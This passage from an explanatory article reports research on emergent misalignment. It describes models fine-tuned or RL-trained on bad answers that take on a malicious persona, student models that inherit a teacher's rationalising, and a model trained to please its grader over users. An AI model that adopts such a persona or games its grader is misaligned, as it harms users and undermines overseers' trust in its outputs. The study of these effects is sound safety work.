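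This probably happens because pretraining exposed the model to many kinds of character, and a malicious one is more likely than a helpful one to give dangerous advice about brakes. Making that advice more likely therefore makes the malicious character more likely too. Here the correlation that spreads the trait comes from what the model learned before fine-tuning, so a developer won't find it just by checking the car advice for malice.

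When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in the training data, misalignment depended on the proportion of incorrect answers. Incorrect data written by people made models broadly misaligned only if fine-tuning had also left them slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. This suggests that some cases come partly from training too hard on poor data, which developers could avoid by stopping earlier. After training a model on insecure code, Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to suppress the misalignment in their tests.

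### The same bad advice through RL

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with RL, which allows a closer comparison of the two methods. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini in four of the same areas, using a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The model became more misaligned as training continued, and its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

SFT might produce this effect by copying the character of the model that wrote the bad answers, since each example contains hundreds of words in that character's style. But the misalignment also appeared with RL, which supplied only a score for each answer. The model must therefore already have been able to play a malicious character, and training on scores was enough to make it do so.

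Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments on "helpful-only" models, trained with little or no safety data. SFT made these models about as misaligned as it made the safety-trained models, but RL made them substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version.

The researchers suggest that the model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers, which makes sense because RL can only reinforce answers the model samples. Suppose a safety-trained model gives malicious-sounding bad advice in 0.1% of its samples and a helpful-only model does so in 5%. RL then has fifty times as many such answers to reinforce in the helpful-only model, while SFT trains both models on the same bad examples. Good safety training before RL may therefore give some protection against a badly chosen reward, but developers shouldn't expect it to protect a model from SFT on bad examples.

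The comparison is imperfect because the SFT experiments used GPT-4o, while the RL experiments used o3-mini, a reasoning model. Longer RL also made the models less coherent, so the researchers reported the latest checkpoints that stayed below set limits on incoherence. This means some models could have trained for longer than others before being measured. In both sets of experiments, the researchers deliberately encouraged wrong answers, so the results provide little evidence about how often normal training causes the same problem.

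### Why filtering can leave a teacher's traits behind

Developers often run SFT on another model's answers after removing the bad ones. The calculation behind the Price equation also shows how much this can achieve. Let k be 1 if the filter keeps an answer and 0 if it removes it. The trait level in the filtered data is

$$\mathbb{E}[s\mid k=1] = \mathbb{E}[s] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(k,s)}{P(k=1)}$$

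so a filter reduces a trait only to the extent that it tends to remove answers with that trait. Suppose a teacher model writes 1,000 answers and makes excuses for questionable choices in 300 of them. The filter removes the 100 answers that break a rule, and 60 of those contain excuses. Excuses still appear in 240 of the remaining 900 answers, or 27%, down from 30%. Every answer now follows the rules, but the student will learn to make excuses almost as often as its teacher.

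This fits the earlier finding that student models learned to rationalise like their teacher from examples that broke no rules. A filter is more useful when it checks for the trait directly, including in the reasoning, but developers have to know which traits to look for.

Reward-seeking can pass from one model to another in this way too. To check their measure, Højmark and colleagues used SFT alone to make a model that they knew was trying to please its grader. They instructed gpt-oss-120b to act on the grader's behalf, kept the transcripts in which it did so, and rewrote the reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction. After fine-tuning on these transcripts, the model followed the grader over users by a gap of 81 percentage points in a test of coding style. The researchers chose examples that would teach this trait, so ordinary data should have a weaker effect. But developers who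 fine-tune a new model on transcripts from an RL-trained one should test it for reward-seeking, even if the new model never goes through RL.
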